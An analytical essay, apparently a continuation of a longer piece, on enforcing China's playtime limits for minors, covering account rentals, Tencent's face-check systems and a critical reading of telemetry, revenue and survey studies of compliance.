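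In other cases the company already knows that the player is a child. The Beijing Internet Court's *游戏平台未成年人实名认证机制落实不到位需担责* (2026) describes a child who used their mother's phone to spend more than 100,000 yuan on a game. The company had recognized the player as a minor but took no effective action. It then displayed a prompt that let the child "edit identity information" without a parent's confirmation. The court declared the contract void, held the platform mainly responsible and ordered a partial refund.

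An auditor could look for this kind of failure in a company's records without knowing who was using each account. An account listed as a minor's one day and an adult's the next deserves a closer look.

The court had to infer from the game's content, the timing of the payments and the player's behavior that the child had made the payments. Parents often struggle to prove this. As the Southern Finance institute explains, they must show that a child spent the money without permission or risk losing the case. Uncertainty about who was playing can therefore keep the limits from applying and later make it harder for parents to get a refund.

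刘 (2025) reports that the same court closed nearly 700 cases in about three years over minors' payments for games and livestreams. The average claim was more than 80,000 yuan. In one case, a child spent over 40,000 yuan in a single night on randomly drawn costumes for game characters. These sums are a poor guide to what children usually spend, since few parents would sue over a small amount.

### The account trade

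Rented accounts became more useful to children in September 2021, when the three-hour weekly limit took effect. Within about a week, sellers were offering two hours on an Honor of Kings account for as little as 33 yuan, according to Dot Esports' *Chinese e-commerce sites are reportedly renting out accounts*.

Around the same time, Tencent announced that it had sued more than 20 account-trading platforms. It also called for new regulations on the trade as soon as possible, China Daily (2021) reported. That month a court ordered two Hubei companies to stop renting out Honor of Kings accounts and a Changsha company to stop promoting and distributing them. Pandaily's *Tencent receives 46906 in lawsuit with game account rental platform* describes these orders as the first of their kind. Tencent also won damages from a rental platform.

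Several parties can profit from one rental, including the account's owner, the shop, the company behind the rental app and the marketplace that hosts the shop. The Southern Finance institute criticized marketplaces for keeping listings whose titles or pictures hinted that an account had already passed the identity check. The trade undermines game companies' safeguards and causes them trouble with regulators, but they also receive whatever a child spends through an adult's account, where the caps for minors do not apply.

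Some children take paid "boosting" jobs, logging in to a weaker player's account to raise its rank. If the account belongs to an adult, the child can play outside the permitted hours. In December 2021 a Shanghai court ordered a boosting app to stop letting minors do this in Honor of Kings, the Southern Finance institute reports. The court also ordered an app store to stop offering the app until it complied.

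Fraudsters exploit the demand for these services. Prosecutors in Hangzhou brought a case over a scam that posed as a boosting service and targeted young players, according to Hangzhou Net's *“游戏代练”幌子下的跨平台诈骗套路* (2026). Several victims were secondary school students under 18. One defendant, whose job was to steer victims to the fraudsters, was 17.

Renting can also leave a family with a large bill. DoNews' *未成年人6元租号开挂致账号永久封禁，家长被判赔1.59万元* reports that a pupil in Guangxi rented a Peacekeeper Elite account for 6 yuan in 2025, using his mother's verified account on a second-hand marketplace. He ran cheating software for ten minutes, and the game's operator banned the account for ten years. A court ordered the family to pay 15,989 yuan to the person who managed the account. DoNews labels the item as machine-generated, so the details need checking. If they are right, the marketplace's identity verification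 did not stop the boy from renting because he was using his mother's account.

### Guiding Case No. 204

China's highest prosecuting body, the Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026), has issued a guiding case, one that other prosecutors should follow, on the rental and sale of accounts to minors. Guiding Case No. 204 combines a criminal prosecution with public-interest action aimed at regulators. The provisions it cites include Article 266 of the Criminal Law, which covers fraud.

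According to the case, prosecutors handling an online crime that involves minors should look for signs that somebody neglected a duty to protect children online. If they find a platform renting or selling game accounts to minors, they can urge the responsible regulator to act. If the regulator still does nothing, they can sue it under Article 25 of the Administrative Procedure Law, which the case also cites. They should also help children harmed by internet addiction and deal with any misconduct by the children themselves.

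Since January 2024, Article 46 of the State Council's *未成年人网络保护条例* (2023), a regulation on protecting minors online, has explicitly forbidden online services from offering account rental or sale to minors. The legal scholar Zhu Wei had already called the practice illegal in 2023, in China Services Info's *Efforts sought to curb minors online addiction*.

The guiding case helps enforcement because it doesn't rely on game companies to find the trade in accounts. A fraud investigation can give prosecutors access to payments and messages between sellers and children, which a game company may never see. But such an investigation begins only after someone reports or discovers a crime, so it is unlikely to find a child who rents an account without any trouble.

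### Games outside the system

A child can also avoid the limits by using a foreign app store to download a different game, or a different version of the same game. This works because China's identity check applies to games released for the mainland. Xiao and colleagues, for example, found no identity verification in the Japanese games they examined.

Games inside China can also run without approval. The Xiamen detachment's *厦门某网络科技公司未经批准擅自上网出版网络游戏案* describes a company that ran two unlicensed games under the names and license details of two approved ones and distributed them through more than ten gaming platforms. The detachment explains that new games had become hard to license and some older licensed games had few players, so companies paid to take over the old licenses. A parent who looked up the license number on the start screen would have found a real license for a different game.

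Unlicensed games with no anti-addiction system can be very small. In one case the Xiamen detachment reported, the company's share of the revenue was 13,927 yuan by April 2024, and the company made no profit. The detachment notes that private versions of games are hard to find because they have so few players.

### Tencent's checks from 2020 to 2026

In June 2020, Tencent began asking for face scans from adults' accounts that it suspected children were using. It asked for the scan when a player logged in or added more than 400 yuan, according to Ye, in *Tencent makes it harder for China’s minors to bypass anti-addiction game limits*. Tencent did not explain how it chose the accounts, but Yicai Global's *Tencent Games Harnesses Facial Recognition to Expose Hiding Minors* mentions two warning signs, spending of more than 400 yuan a month and a sudden rise in payments. Players who failed the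 check came under the limits for minors.

The 400-yuan threshold equals the legal monthly cap for players aged 16 and 17. A 12-year-old on a parent's account could therefore spend 390 yuan a month, almost double the cap for that age, without crossing the threshold. A child who played all night but spent nothing would have shown neither of the two signs.

Midnight Patrol, which Tencent launched in July 2021, ran in more than 60 games during the night ban and did not depend on spending. Tencent checked anyone playing on an adult's identity in those hours, according to Inquirer's *China’s Tencent turns to facial recognition to snag late-night child gamers* (2021). The company also began requiring a face scan to change parental controls, because some children had taken their parents' phones and changed the settings. Tencent would treat anyone who "refuses or fails" the night check as a minor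 and disconnect them, according to the company statement quoted by Greig (2021) in *Tencent’s latest strategy to stop kids playing games late at night*.

Under Midnight Patrol, Tencent treated the player as a child until a face scan proved otherwise, whereas officials gave players with unfinished identity checks the benefit of the doubt. Under a softer rule, a child could have declined the scan and kept playing. But the strict rule also shut out adults who objected to the scan or had a broken camera, so a count of the players it logged out would include adults.

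A few weeks later, an Honor of Kings account registered to a 60-year-old defeated five opponents in a row at 3 a.m. Many people online assumed that a child had been playing, though the player may well have been a skilled 60-year-old. Tencent investigated but could not tell whether someone had asked the 60-year-old to pass the face check for them, the South China Morning Post reports. The company said it had no authority to investigate beyond its own data.

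A face check confirms only that the right adult was in front of the camera for a few seconds. A grandmother can pass it and hand the phone to her grandson, who can play until the next check. More frequent checks would shorten that time, but they would also interrupt adults more often, and a grandmother willing to help could pass those too. An AI companion that scanned a user's face only at sign-up would have the same weakness, and its duties might continue for months after the scan.

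Other companies decided whom to check based on how people played. In March 2022 NetEase began flagging possible minors from their login times, hours of play and spending, according to the Southern Finance institute. It then asked them to verify their identity by face scan or other means. The same month, 37 Interactive began spot checks on accounts with unusual activity.

Tencent next targeted rented accounts with Bomb Lock, which it introduced in the summer of 2024, and later added a database of risky accounts, TechNode reports. Once Tencent flags an account as a suspected rental, the player has three minutes to verify their identity on the device in use, or the account faces restrictions. This check is harder to pass with a stranger's account than with a relative's, because an owner in another city can't easily scan their face on a child's phone in time, while a parent in the next room can.

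In 2026 Tencent added AI tools, some to detect children and others to help parents supervise them. For the winter holiday, when minors could play for 15 hours over 29 days, the company said it would use more face checks and improve its models for spotting suspected minors and account rentals. According to *腾讯游戏启动2026寒假未保专项行动* (勃潺, 2026), it would run checks at login, during play and at payment. Parents could get a weekly report that flagged play after 22:00 or during school hours. Another tool, still in limited testing, would let parents manage all the game accounts under their own names and require a face check at login. The father in Henan might have learned nothing from this tool, because his son had used his sister's identity.

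Under the summer measures, Tencent would also continually reassess each player's risk level from their behavior and combine face checks with voice analysis, age estimation and a search for signs that someone else was playing. Deep News' *Tencent Gaming Unveils Enhanced 2026 Summer Youth Protection Initiative*, an item on an investors' news feed, repeats these company claims without giving results. In principle, such methods could detect a grandson playing on his grandmother's account, because they examine play after the face check, but they could also mistake an adult for a child.

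### Why the number of checks is a poor measure

By January 2025 Tencent had used Bomb Lock more than eight million times, TechNode reports. Over about six months, that is roughly 45,000 times a day. Tencent was running the system on a large scale, but the total does not measure how well the system protected children. Tencent could have used it on the same account more than once. Adults rent accounts too, so a rental that Tencent stopped did not necessarily involve a child. The total would rise if Tencent got better at finding rentals, but also if the rental trade grew or Tencent wrongly flagged more players.

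In a hypothetical example, children use 50,000 adults' accounts at each of two companies, and each company checks 100,000 different accounts.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Children checked | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Children stopped | 36,000 | 1,000 |
| Children missed | 14,000 | 49,000 |
| Adults checked | 60,000 | 96,000 |
| Adults wrongly stopped | 600 | 4,800 |

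Both companies could truthfully announce 100,000 checks. Company A stopped 72 percent of the children and wrongly stopped 1 percent of the adults it checked. Company B stopped 2 percent of the children and 5 percent of the adults. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know how many children each company missed and how many adults it wrongly stopped. Tencent's total includes neither number.

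A company could fairly easily estimate how many adults it wrongly stopped by counting the stopped players who later proved they were adults. The number of children it missed is much harder to estimate, because the company does not know about them. Researchers could rent a sample of accounts, play on them as a child might, and count how many the company caught. That would give a detection rate for rented accounts, but not for accounts that belonged to a grandparent.

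Another Tencent figure has a similar weakness. According to China Services Info, an industry report credited the rules with curbing addiction and cited Tencent's finding that minors played 92 percent less in July 2022 than a year earlier. If Tencent counted only accounts verified as belonging to minors, a child who switched to an adult's account would have lowered the total as much as one who stopped playing.

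### Privacy and the burden on adults

The argument for face checks is that names and identity numbers are too easy to borrow. A child may know a parent's number, and a seller can pass a stranger's login details to any number of buyers. Using an adult's face takes more effort, because the adult has to be present and either willing or fooled. For most adults the check lasts only a few seconds. Parents such as the father in Henan want companies to be stricter, and the sums in the Beijing cases help to explain why.

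The argument against face checks is that a rule about children now requires adults to scan their faces to play a legal game. Greig reported privacy concerns about facial recognition when Midnight Patrol began, but the critics she cites were discussing a 2017 policy on real-name registration. They said it would make security breaches more likely and help the government monitor citizens. Face checks make both worries more serious. People can't change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password. The national log already records when adults' accounts are online, and a successful scan adds evidence that the named person was there.

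The penalty for refusing also weakens any claim that adults consent freely, because an adult treated as a minor at 23:00 can't play at all. Yicai Global reports that in 2020 Tencent noted the lack of a unified national standard for facial recognition and promised to proceed cautiously, weighing privacy and information security against the protection of minors. Within 13 months it had moved from checking suspected accounts to checking adults' accounts throughout the night.

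The burden of face checks depends on how well a company chooses whom to check. If children were using one in 20 of the adults' accounts online at night, a company that checked every account would scan 19 adults for every child. Analyzing behavior first could spare most of those adults a scan, but the company would then have to monitor how all of them play. Voice analysis could also pick up other people in the room who haven't consented to it.

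Face checks often burden people who did not cause the problem. An adult who lives alone still has to scan their face, while a child can get past the check if a grandmother is willing to scan hers. The checks are easier to justify against accounts rented from strangers, because the owner is usually not there to scan their face. How well the checks work overall therefore depends on whether children mostly borrow accounts from family or rent them from strangers, and an auditor cannot tell which from a company's total number of checks.

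Article 46 of the 2024 regulation requires game companies to verify minors' identities through the national system and other "necessary means". It does not mention faces, although 华龙网 describes the regulation as requiring face checks throughout the industry. A company that scans fewer faces than Tencent is therefore not necessarily breaking the law, and one that scans every adult at night cannot justify this by citing Article 46 alone.

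## What playtime logs and app revenue show

Company totals, such as Tencent's count of its checks on rented accounts, don't show whether children as a group played less. Two studies examined this question using records that Chinese game companies did not compile. Zendle and colleagues used playing times logged by Unity Technologies, which makes game-building software used by developers around the world. Wang used estimates of iPhone app revenue. Neither set of records includes players' ages.

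### Seven billion hours of play

Unity offers developers a service that automatically records usage data, called telemetry, including how long each player spends in a game each day. Zendle and colleagues obtained the logs for play from mainland Chinese internet addresses over 22 weeks, 11 before and 11 after the limit of 1.5 hours a day took effect on 1 November 2019. They ended the study period in mid-January 2020 to keep the pandemic from affecting the data. The logs cover 7.04 billion hours of play, almost 1.2 million game identifiers and about 2.4 billion profiles. The profiles outnumber China's population because Unity gives a player a new profile in every game.

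The researchers registered their definitions and main analyses in advance. Each week, they classified a profile as heavy if it logged more than four hours of play a day on at least six days. Almost any difference is statistically significant in a sample this large, so they also set an odds ratio of 2.0 as the threshold for a difference that would matter in practice. The odds are the number of heavy profiles divided by the number of other profiles, and the odds ratio compares the odds in two periods. The rule would therefore have had to halve the odds of heavy play to count as a meaningful success.

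The average share of heavy profiles rose from 0.77 percent before the rule to 0.88 percent afterwards. This is a small rise, with an odds ratio of 1.14, well below the threshold. Average playing time also rose, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week per profile.

The researchers also compared each week before the rule with each week after it. The 121 odds ratios range from 0.61 to 1.68, so none reached the threshold. The ratios in the published table appear to be inverted. According to the caption, a ratio below 1 means heavy play was less common after the rule, but 87 of the ratios are below 1, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rise. The table would fit the main result if the researchers divided the earlier week's odds by the later week's. Either way, some pairs of weeks differed by much more than the two periods did.

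A second analysis followed 10,000 randomly chosen profiles whose owners had played at least once in every one of the 22 weeks. They played more than most, with a median of 5.55 hours a week. Their heavy play tended to decline over the period, as it did in a sample from 2017, when no limit began. This is probably because people play a game less the longer they have had it. The researchers therefore tested whether heavy play dropped below this trend once the rule took effect. Instead, the odds of heavy play were 1.25 times what the trend alone would imply. The researchers kept profiles that seemed to move abroad after the rule, so the sample could include players who had started using a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

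Heavy play also rose in other countries over the same 22 weeks, with larger increases in Belgium, Poland, Russia, Sweden and Ukraine than in China. When the researchers compared Chinese profiles with others in East Asia, they found no significant change after the rule. They concluded that the rise in China was not evidence that the policy had backfired.

Reviewers then asked for the same comparison before and after 1 September 2021, when the three-hour weekly limit began. The share of heavy profiles rose from 0.44 to 0.59 percent, and average playing time rose from 1.29 to 1.51 hours a week. This period fell within the pandemic, which the researchers had deliberately avoided in the 2019 data. In a separate study, Zendle and his co-authors (2023) found no evidence that lockdowns increased heavy gaming, so the pandemic isn't an obvious explanation for the rise.

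### What full compliance would have looked like

Most of the players in these logs were probably adults, whom the rule did not affect. Zendle and colleagues cite Tencent's report that minors accounted for 6.4 percent of the time people in China spent on its games in September 2020. Suppose that 6.4 percent of the Unity profiles belonged to minors, that minors were as likely as adults to play heavily, and that all of them stopped playing heavily on 1 November 2019. The share of heavy profiles would then have been:

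0.77% × (1 − 0.064) ≈ 0.72%

A rule that ended all heavy play by children would have lowered the overall share of heavy play by 0.05 percentage points, for an odds ratio of about 0.94. The actual share rose by 0.11 points, a change the researchers consider too small to matter. If the rule had ended children's heavy play while heavy play among adults rose from 0.77 to 0.94 percent, the overall share would have been 0.88 percent, which is what the researchers found.

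The 6.4 percent is a rough guide. It is a share of playing time, not of profiles, and it comes from one company ten months after the rule began, when children who obeyed it were already playing less. Children may also have been more likely than adults to play heavily. The table below therefore also uses a larger share, 15.7 percent, the proportion of Chinese internet users who were aged 6 to 19 in June 2021, according to official figures that Wang cites. Each row is calculated as if all heavy play by minors stopped and nothing else changed.

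| Minors' share of profiles | Minors' rate of heavy play before the rule | Heavy profiles after the rule | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | Same as adults' | 0.72% | 0.94 |
| 6.4% | Three times adults' | 0.64% | 0.83 |
| 15.7% | Same as adults' | 0.65% | 0.84 |
| 15.7% | Three times adults' | 0.49% | 0.64 |

Even in the last row, the drop is less than half. Minors had 6.4 percent of the profiles, so a drop of half would have required them to be about 15 times as likely as adults to play heavily.

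Full compliance could even have left the figure unchanged, because it is the share of heavy players among the profiles active each week. If children had the same habits as adults and every child had stopped playing, they would have disappeared from both the heavy profiles and the total, and the share would have stayed at 0.77 percent. The 10,000-profile sample could not have shown that children had stopped either, because it excluded anyone who skipped a game for even one week.

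The definition of heavy play also misses many children who obeyed. A 14-year-old who went from three hours a day to 1.5 would have halved her playing time without ever counting as a heavy player. A boy who played three different games for a total of six hours a day might not have counted either, because he had a separate profile for each game.

Average playing time avoids that problem, but it still includes adults, so it changes little when minors play less. If minors accounted for 6.4 percent of all playing time and had cut theirs by half, the average would have fallen by about three minutes a week, but it rose by about seven.

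The 2021 comparison is an even weaker test of whether limits reduce heavy play. The 2019 rule already limited children to at most three hours on any day if they played on their own accounts in games that enforced it. These children could not have been heavy players in August 2021, so the stricter limit could not have turned them into light ones. Only children who used adults' accounts or played games that did not enforce the rule could still play heavily.

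The null result therefore can't show that minors ignored the limits. But it makes it unlikely that minors did most of the heavy play in these games and then largely stopped, unless adults' heavy play rose sharply at the same time. An auditor would face the same difficulty with chatbot logs that don't include users' ages.

### The case that the policy failed

Zendle and colleagues call the lack of data on players' ages a key limitation and accept that children could have played less while adults played more. They still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective.

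The researchers first looked for other reasons why heavy play had not fallen. Six public holidays fell in the weeks before the rule and only one in the weeks after it, so holidays should have made the policy look more effective than it was. The result also did not depend on their threshold for heavy play, because average playing time rose as well. They found no fall among players who might have switched to a VPN.

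Zendle and colleagues also point to other countries' attempts to restrict what young people could do online. Minors in the United States have bought e-cigarettes online with false identification. In a 2021 survey of adolescents, most respondents had viewed online pornography, many of them with a VPN. The researchers therefore had good reason to expect Chinese children to find ways around a limit on games, and they consider sharing adults' accounts a plausible route. A father's profile would show more hours if his son started using it too, even if neither played more than before.

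In one check, the researchers looked for a rise in the number of new games players opened on their devices, which might have meant that children were opening extra accounts. Instead, the average fell from 127 million a week before the rule to 119 million after it. This result is ambiguous, because the number would also have fallen if some children had stopped trying new games.

These arguments make failure plausible, but they don't solve the problem of dilution, because the checks on holidays, averages and VPNs all use the same mixture of adults and children. The main comparison also covers only the first 11 weeks of the 2019 rule, before games had to connect to the national identity system, so it is poor evidence about later enforcement.

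Summaries of the study have sometimes claimed more than the study does. *No Evidence of Reduction in Heavy Gaming Following Chinese Playtime Mandates*, a white paper by Zendle and Drachen (2023), concludes that the regulation "did not lead to a significant reduction in heavy gaming". The journal article reports only that it found no evidence of a reduction, and its title limits that finding to "one segment" of the industry.

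Supporters of the policy had made stronger claims with less evidence. In the University of York's *Effectiveness of video gameplay restrictions questioned in new study* (2023), Xiao, a co-author of the study, mentions industry-affiliated claims that the policy had "solved video game addiction". He argues that researchers independent of the industry should monitor such policies. The Unity logs don't support those claims, but they can't disprove them either because they lack players' ages.

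### Small developers and displacement

This segment consists mostly of small games. Zendle and colleagues think Unity's data mainly cover independent developers, and they estimate that tens of thousands of companies made the games in their sample. Many of these companies may be unable to afford identity checks, and regulators watch them less closely than they watch Tencent.

If large companies enforced the limits and small ones did not, some children may have moved from the large companies' games to the small companies' games. This shift to a less restricted service, called displacement, could have increased heavy play in Unity's logs even as children's total playing time fell. The researchers mention this possibility but advise caution because the increase was below their threshold. They also could not test it, because Unity does not link a player's profiles across games.

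Tencent's own figures are very different. Its *Announcement of the Results* (2021), a stock exchange filing, reports that minors' share of the time spent on its games in China fell from 6.4 percent in September 2020 to 0.7 percent in September 2021, the first month of the stricter limit. If adults' playing time stayed the same, minors' time fell by about 90 percent. But like Tencent's figure for July 2022, that share would also have fallen if children had switched to adults' accounts or to small developers' games.

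The filing and the Unity study are therefore compatible. Children may have left Tencent's games for smaller ones, kept playing on adults' accounts, or played less while adults accounted for most of the playtime in the Unity logs, and all three could have happened at once.

Phone records offer some evidence that at least some minors played less. *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence* (Barwick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used monthly app-usage records from a mobile carrier to study 6,430 students at a university in southern China. Only 8 percent of the students were under 18 when the 2019 rule began, but the carrier also knew the ages of the friends they had called before college. Students had about four underage friends on average.

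After the rule took effect, students with more underage friends cut their gaming time more. In one of the study's regressions, each additional underage friend was associated with about 3 percent less time on game apps. Friends often play games such as Honor of Kings in teams. If the underage friends had kept playing on adults' accounts, their older friends would have had little reason to cut back.

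This effect faded after about seven months of college time, which spanned more than a calendar year because the researchers left out vacations and the spring of 2020. Barwick and colleagues attribute the fading to friends turning 18. But they also updated each student's number of underage friends over time, so birthdays alone should not have weakened the effect of each friend who was still underage. Those friends may have learned to get around the limits. The study covers only phone use at one university, and the researchers inferred what minors did from the behavior of older students, so the results can't provide a national estimate.

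### What iPhone apps earned

Wang studied the stricter 2021 limit. He started with the 1,500 top-earning iPhone apps in China on 1 August 2021 and kept the 791 that were active throughout the year before and the year after the change. About half were games. His revenue figures are estimates from Qimai, a commercial analytics firm, based on Apple's rankings and data from partner companies.

He used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in games' revenue with the change in other apps' revenue over the same period. If the two would otherwise have followed the same trend, he can attribute any difference in their trends after 1 September to the limit. The analysis covered May 2021 to March 2022.

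Wang reports that revenue from games rated 9+ fell by about 12 percent relative to non-game apps. Games with other ratings showed no clear change. Revenue from book apps rose by about 23 percent relative to other apps outside gaming and recreation, while revenue from education apps fell by about 17 percent.

These percentages are slightly off because Wang measured revenue in logarithms and read the coefficients directly as percentages. The exact changes are a fall of 11.4 percent for games rated 9+ (e^(−0.121) − 1) and a gain of 25.9 percent for book apps (e^0.230 − 1). The table shows the converted figures, with 95 percent ranges and p-values calculated from his standard errors. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the limit had no effect.

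| Apps | Coefficient (standard error) | Change in revenue | 95% range | p-value in the draft | p-value implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games rated 4+ | 0.091 (0.107) | +10% | −11% to +35% | 0.402 | 0.40 |
| Games rated 9+ | −0.121 (0.046) | −11% | −19% to −3% | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Games rated 12+ | −0.032 (0.036) | −3% | −10% to +4% | 0.368 | 0.37 |
| Games rated 17+ | 0.076 (0.038) | +8% | 0% to +16% | 0.395 | 0.046 |
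| Books | 0.230 (0.054) | +26% | +13% to +40% | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| Education | −0.172 (0.071) | −16% | −27% to −3% | 0.017 | 0.015 |

The p-value for games rated 17+ does not match its standard error. If the standard error is right, these games gained about 8 percent, which is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. If the p-value is right, the standard error should be about 0.089 instead of 0.038. The difference matters because Wang cites the lack of a clear change in these games as support for his view that the limit mainly affected games popular with children. A real gain could mean that some children had moved to games for adults, or that games for adults were growing for unrelated reasons.

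The result for games rated 9+ holds up better. Wang tested four groups of games, which makes a false positive more likely, but the p-value stays below 0.05 even when multiplied by four. The sample is small, though, with only 87 of the 791 apps rated 9+, and some of those may not have been games. The range for games rated 4+ is so wide that they could have lost as much as games rated 9+.

Displacement can also exaggerate the limit's effect in Wang's study, which compared the games with all other apps, including the book apps that gained revenue. If children who could no longer play spent more on e-books, the method would show a fall for a game even if its revenue stayed flat. In the Unity logs, displacement could instead have hidden an effect.

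The gain for book apps is the clearest sign of displacement in Wang's results, but the estimates don't show who was reading. He also describes a shift to social media, although the gain in that category was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). He suggests that users moved time or money away from education apps after the limit. But the government had also begun a crackdown on private tutoring in July 2021, which could have cut those apps' revenue without any change in gaming.

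### Why revenue is a poor guide to children's playing time

Wang infers the number of players from revenue by assuming that average revenue per active user stays constant. But he acknowledges that the limit could also have changed how much children spend.

In Tencent's filing, minors' share of playing time fell by 89 percent, from 6.4 to 0.7 percent, while their share of spending fell by 77 percent, from 4.8 to 1.1 percent. Relative to adults, the minors that Tencent could still identify were spending about twice as much per hour as a year earlier. Someone who had only the spending figures would have underestimated the drop in minors' playing time.

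The same filing gives reason to doubt that children's spending could explain the whole fall in revenue for games rated 9+. If adults' spending had stayed the same, the drop in minors' share would have reduced Tencent's receipts by about 3.7 percent. A game could lose 11.4 percent of its revenue through minors alone only if it had earned at least that share from them, which is more than twice their share at Tencent in 2020. Some games popular with children may well have done so, and a loss of 3.7 percent is within the range Wang's estimate allows. But his data don't show how much any game earned from children.

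Apple's ratings can't show how old a game's players are, because they describe its content. A 4+ rating means a game is suitable for everyone, and many of its players may be adults who like puzzles. Teenagers may prefer games rated 12+ or 17+. Wang makes the same point, yet he also reads the fall in games rated 9+ as evidence that minors complied.

The timetable of the 2021 limit allows a better test. Minors could not play at all from Monday to Thursday, so if they obeyed, games should have lost more revenue on those days than at weekends. Few other influences on adults' spending would follow that pattern. Wang writes that game revenue and downloads fell substantially on weekdays, while the weekend effects were smaller or positive. These would be some of the most persuasive results in the study, but the draft gives no estimates or standard errors for them. He has since switched to household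 survey data, which record ages, so he can compare minors with adults directly.

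## What surveys of young people show

Surveys record each player's age, which the Unity logs and app revenue do not, but researchers have to trust the answers. The most thorough survey study, Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* (2026), examines China's three-hour weekly limit using the China Family Panel Studies, a national household survey that Peking University runs every two years. Wang concludes that minors sharply reduced their gaming and internet use, with "substantial but incomplete compliance". He had called compliance "high" in his working paper of the same title, which gives the detailed estimates.

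### Minors and their older schoolmates

Wang again used difference-in-differences, this time comparing people instead of apps. His sample was 1,360 high school students aged 16 to 19 from the 2020 and 2022 surveys. The limit applied to students under 18 but not to their slightly older schoolmates. Subtracting the older students' change from the minors' change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a school closure.

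The last column of this table does that subtraction with the working paper's simple averages.

| | Under 18: 2020 → 2022 | 18 and over: 2020 → 2022 | Minors' change minus older students' change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes online per day | 256 → 237 | 272 → 328 | About −75 |
| Play online games | 59% → 60% | 57% → 63% | −5 points |
| Play every day | 23% → 19% | 25% → 26% | −5 points |
| Hours of sleep | 7.67 → 7.42 | 7.71 → 7.75 | −0.29 |
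| Hours of study | 8.51 → 8.41 | 8.78 → 8.75 | −0.07 |

Wang then adjusted for sex, household registration, parents' education and province. His preferred estimate is that the limit cut minors' time online by 56 minutes a day, from an average of 259. He also estimates that the share who played at all fell by 10 to 11 percentage points, from 58 percent. With less certainty, he estimates that the share who played daily fell by 8 to 9 points, from 24 percent.

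Most of the gap in internet use arose because older students went online more; minors cut their use by only about 19 minutes. Wang's method assumes that without the limit, minors would have increased their use as much as the older students did. That is plausible, since both surveys took place during the pandemic, but he could not check it for gaming because the survey had no gaming questions before 2020. If something unrelated to the limit increased only the older students' use in 2022, the limit would look more effective than it was.

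The adjustments also double the estimated fall in the share who play at all, from 5 points to more than 10. One likely reason is that boys made up 45 percent of the minors in 2020 and 53 percent in 2022, while their share of the older group fell. If boys play more than girls, the unadjusted averages understate the decline. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but with only 300 to 400 students in each group, chance differences in who took part affect the estimate a good deal. When Wang included people aged 16 to 19 who were not in high school, he found no clear fall in the share who played, though their time online still fell by about 42 minutes.

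Daily play is a better test of compliance than whether minors play at all, because those who play only in the permitted hours still count as players. In an ordinary week, nobody under 18 should be able to play online games daily on their own account, yet 19 percent of the minors in 2022 reported playing daily. Some may have meant offline games, but the figure fits "incomplete" compliance better than "high" compliance.

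Internet use fell most, by about 89 minutes a day, among students from households of four people or fewer. Wang found no clear change in larger households. He suggests that parents in small families may supervise more closely, or that their children may have fewer relatives whose accounts they can borrow. The second explanation would fit the court and press cases of children using siblings' and grandparents' identities, but his data can't distinguish between the two.

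### Applying the rule, changing behavior and improving lives

A time limit can be judged by whether companies apply it to minors' accounts, whether minors play less, and whether they are better off. The Southern Finance audits tested whether companies applied the limit. Wang's figures on gaming and internet use measure minors' behavior. He also looked for improvements in welfare, and found no detectable short-run gain in school performance and no clear increase in study time.

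The measure of school performance could easily have missed an improvement. Students in the household survey rated their rank in their class and school year from 1 to 5. A 16-year-old's classmates are nearly all minors too, so if the limit helped everyone equally, nobody's rank would rise.

Wang therefore also used scores from a mock college entrance exam that 19,203 final-year students in the city of Binzhou took in January 2022. The records include dates of birth, so he could calculate how much of the autumn term each student had spent under the limit. A student who turned 18 in mid-October could play without restrictions for about three months before the exam, while one who turned 18 in February was restricted the whole time. In a simple version of the analysis, a full term without the limit was associated with scores about 0.11 standard deviations lower. The estimates from his main method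 were too imprecise to rule out zero effect, and the published version reports no robust effect on exam results.

The evidence on health is weaker. Wang found no clear gain in physical health and some signs of lower mental well-being. Minors' ratings of their happiness, life satisfaction and enjoyment fell by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation relative to those of older students. Wang suggests that teenagers may have missed a favorite way to relax, but the pandemic could also have affected the two age groups differently.

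The loss of sleep may be larger than the working paper reports. Wang reads his estimate of −0.045 as a fraction of an hour, or about three minutes a night. But he used a model that estimates proportional changes for outcomes measured in hours, so the figure appears to mean about 4 percent less sleep, or 20 minutes. The averages in the table show a similar relative loss of 17 minutes. The result is not statistically significant after his correction for testing many outcomes, so it could be due to chance. Still, it doesn't support the official hope that children who play less will sleep more.

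The gaming limit is unlikely to have caused most of the drop in sedentary time that another study found among about 7,000 students in Guangxi. The students spent an average of 46 fewer minutes a day sitting or lying down while awake, according to Cosmos' *Mandating out of schools work limits gaming has health benefits in kids*. But the government had also restricted homework and private tutoring in the same period. Courthouse News adds that the drop came mainly from television and computers, and that the students spent no less time on phones, consoles and tablets. Chinese children mostly play on phones, as CNNIC's *第5次全国未成年人互联网使用情况调查报告* (2023), an official survey of 31,688 minors, found.

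Some children may have moved to other entertainment. *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2021 survey of 430 children who had played for at least two hours a day before the limit. When they wanted to play but couldn't, 59 percent said they watched short videos, 38 percent said they went out with family or friends, and 36 percent said they played sport. These answers don't show whether they did any of these things more than before. Wang found no clear shift to short videos when he compared minors with older students.

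### A year of questionnaires in rural China

Yang and colleagues followed younger participants, 459 rural adolescents with an average age of 14, through online questionnaires in September 2021, March 2022 and September 2022. They measured smartphone addiction with a ten-question scale that runs from 10 to 60. They placed boys who scored above 31 and girls who scored above 33 at the first survey in an "addiction group", and everyone else in a "non-addiction group". The table adds averages for all participants, calculated from the two groups.

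| | Addiction group (151) | Non-addiction group (308) | All (459) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction score, September 2021 | 41.4 | 20.0 | 27.0 |
| Addiction score, March 2022 | 35.3 | 20.6 | 25.5 |
| Addiction score, September 2022 | 29.6 | 20.7 | 23.6 |
| Hours of phone games per week, September 2021 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Hours of phone games per week, September 2022 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The average score in the addiction group fell by almost 12 points, to below the threshold for addiction. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits had an effect on playing time large enough to matter in practice.

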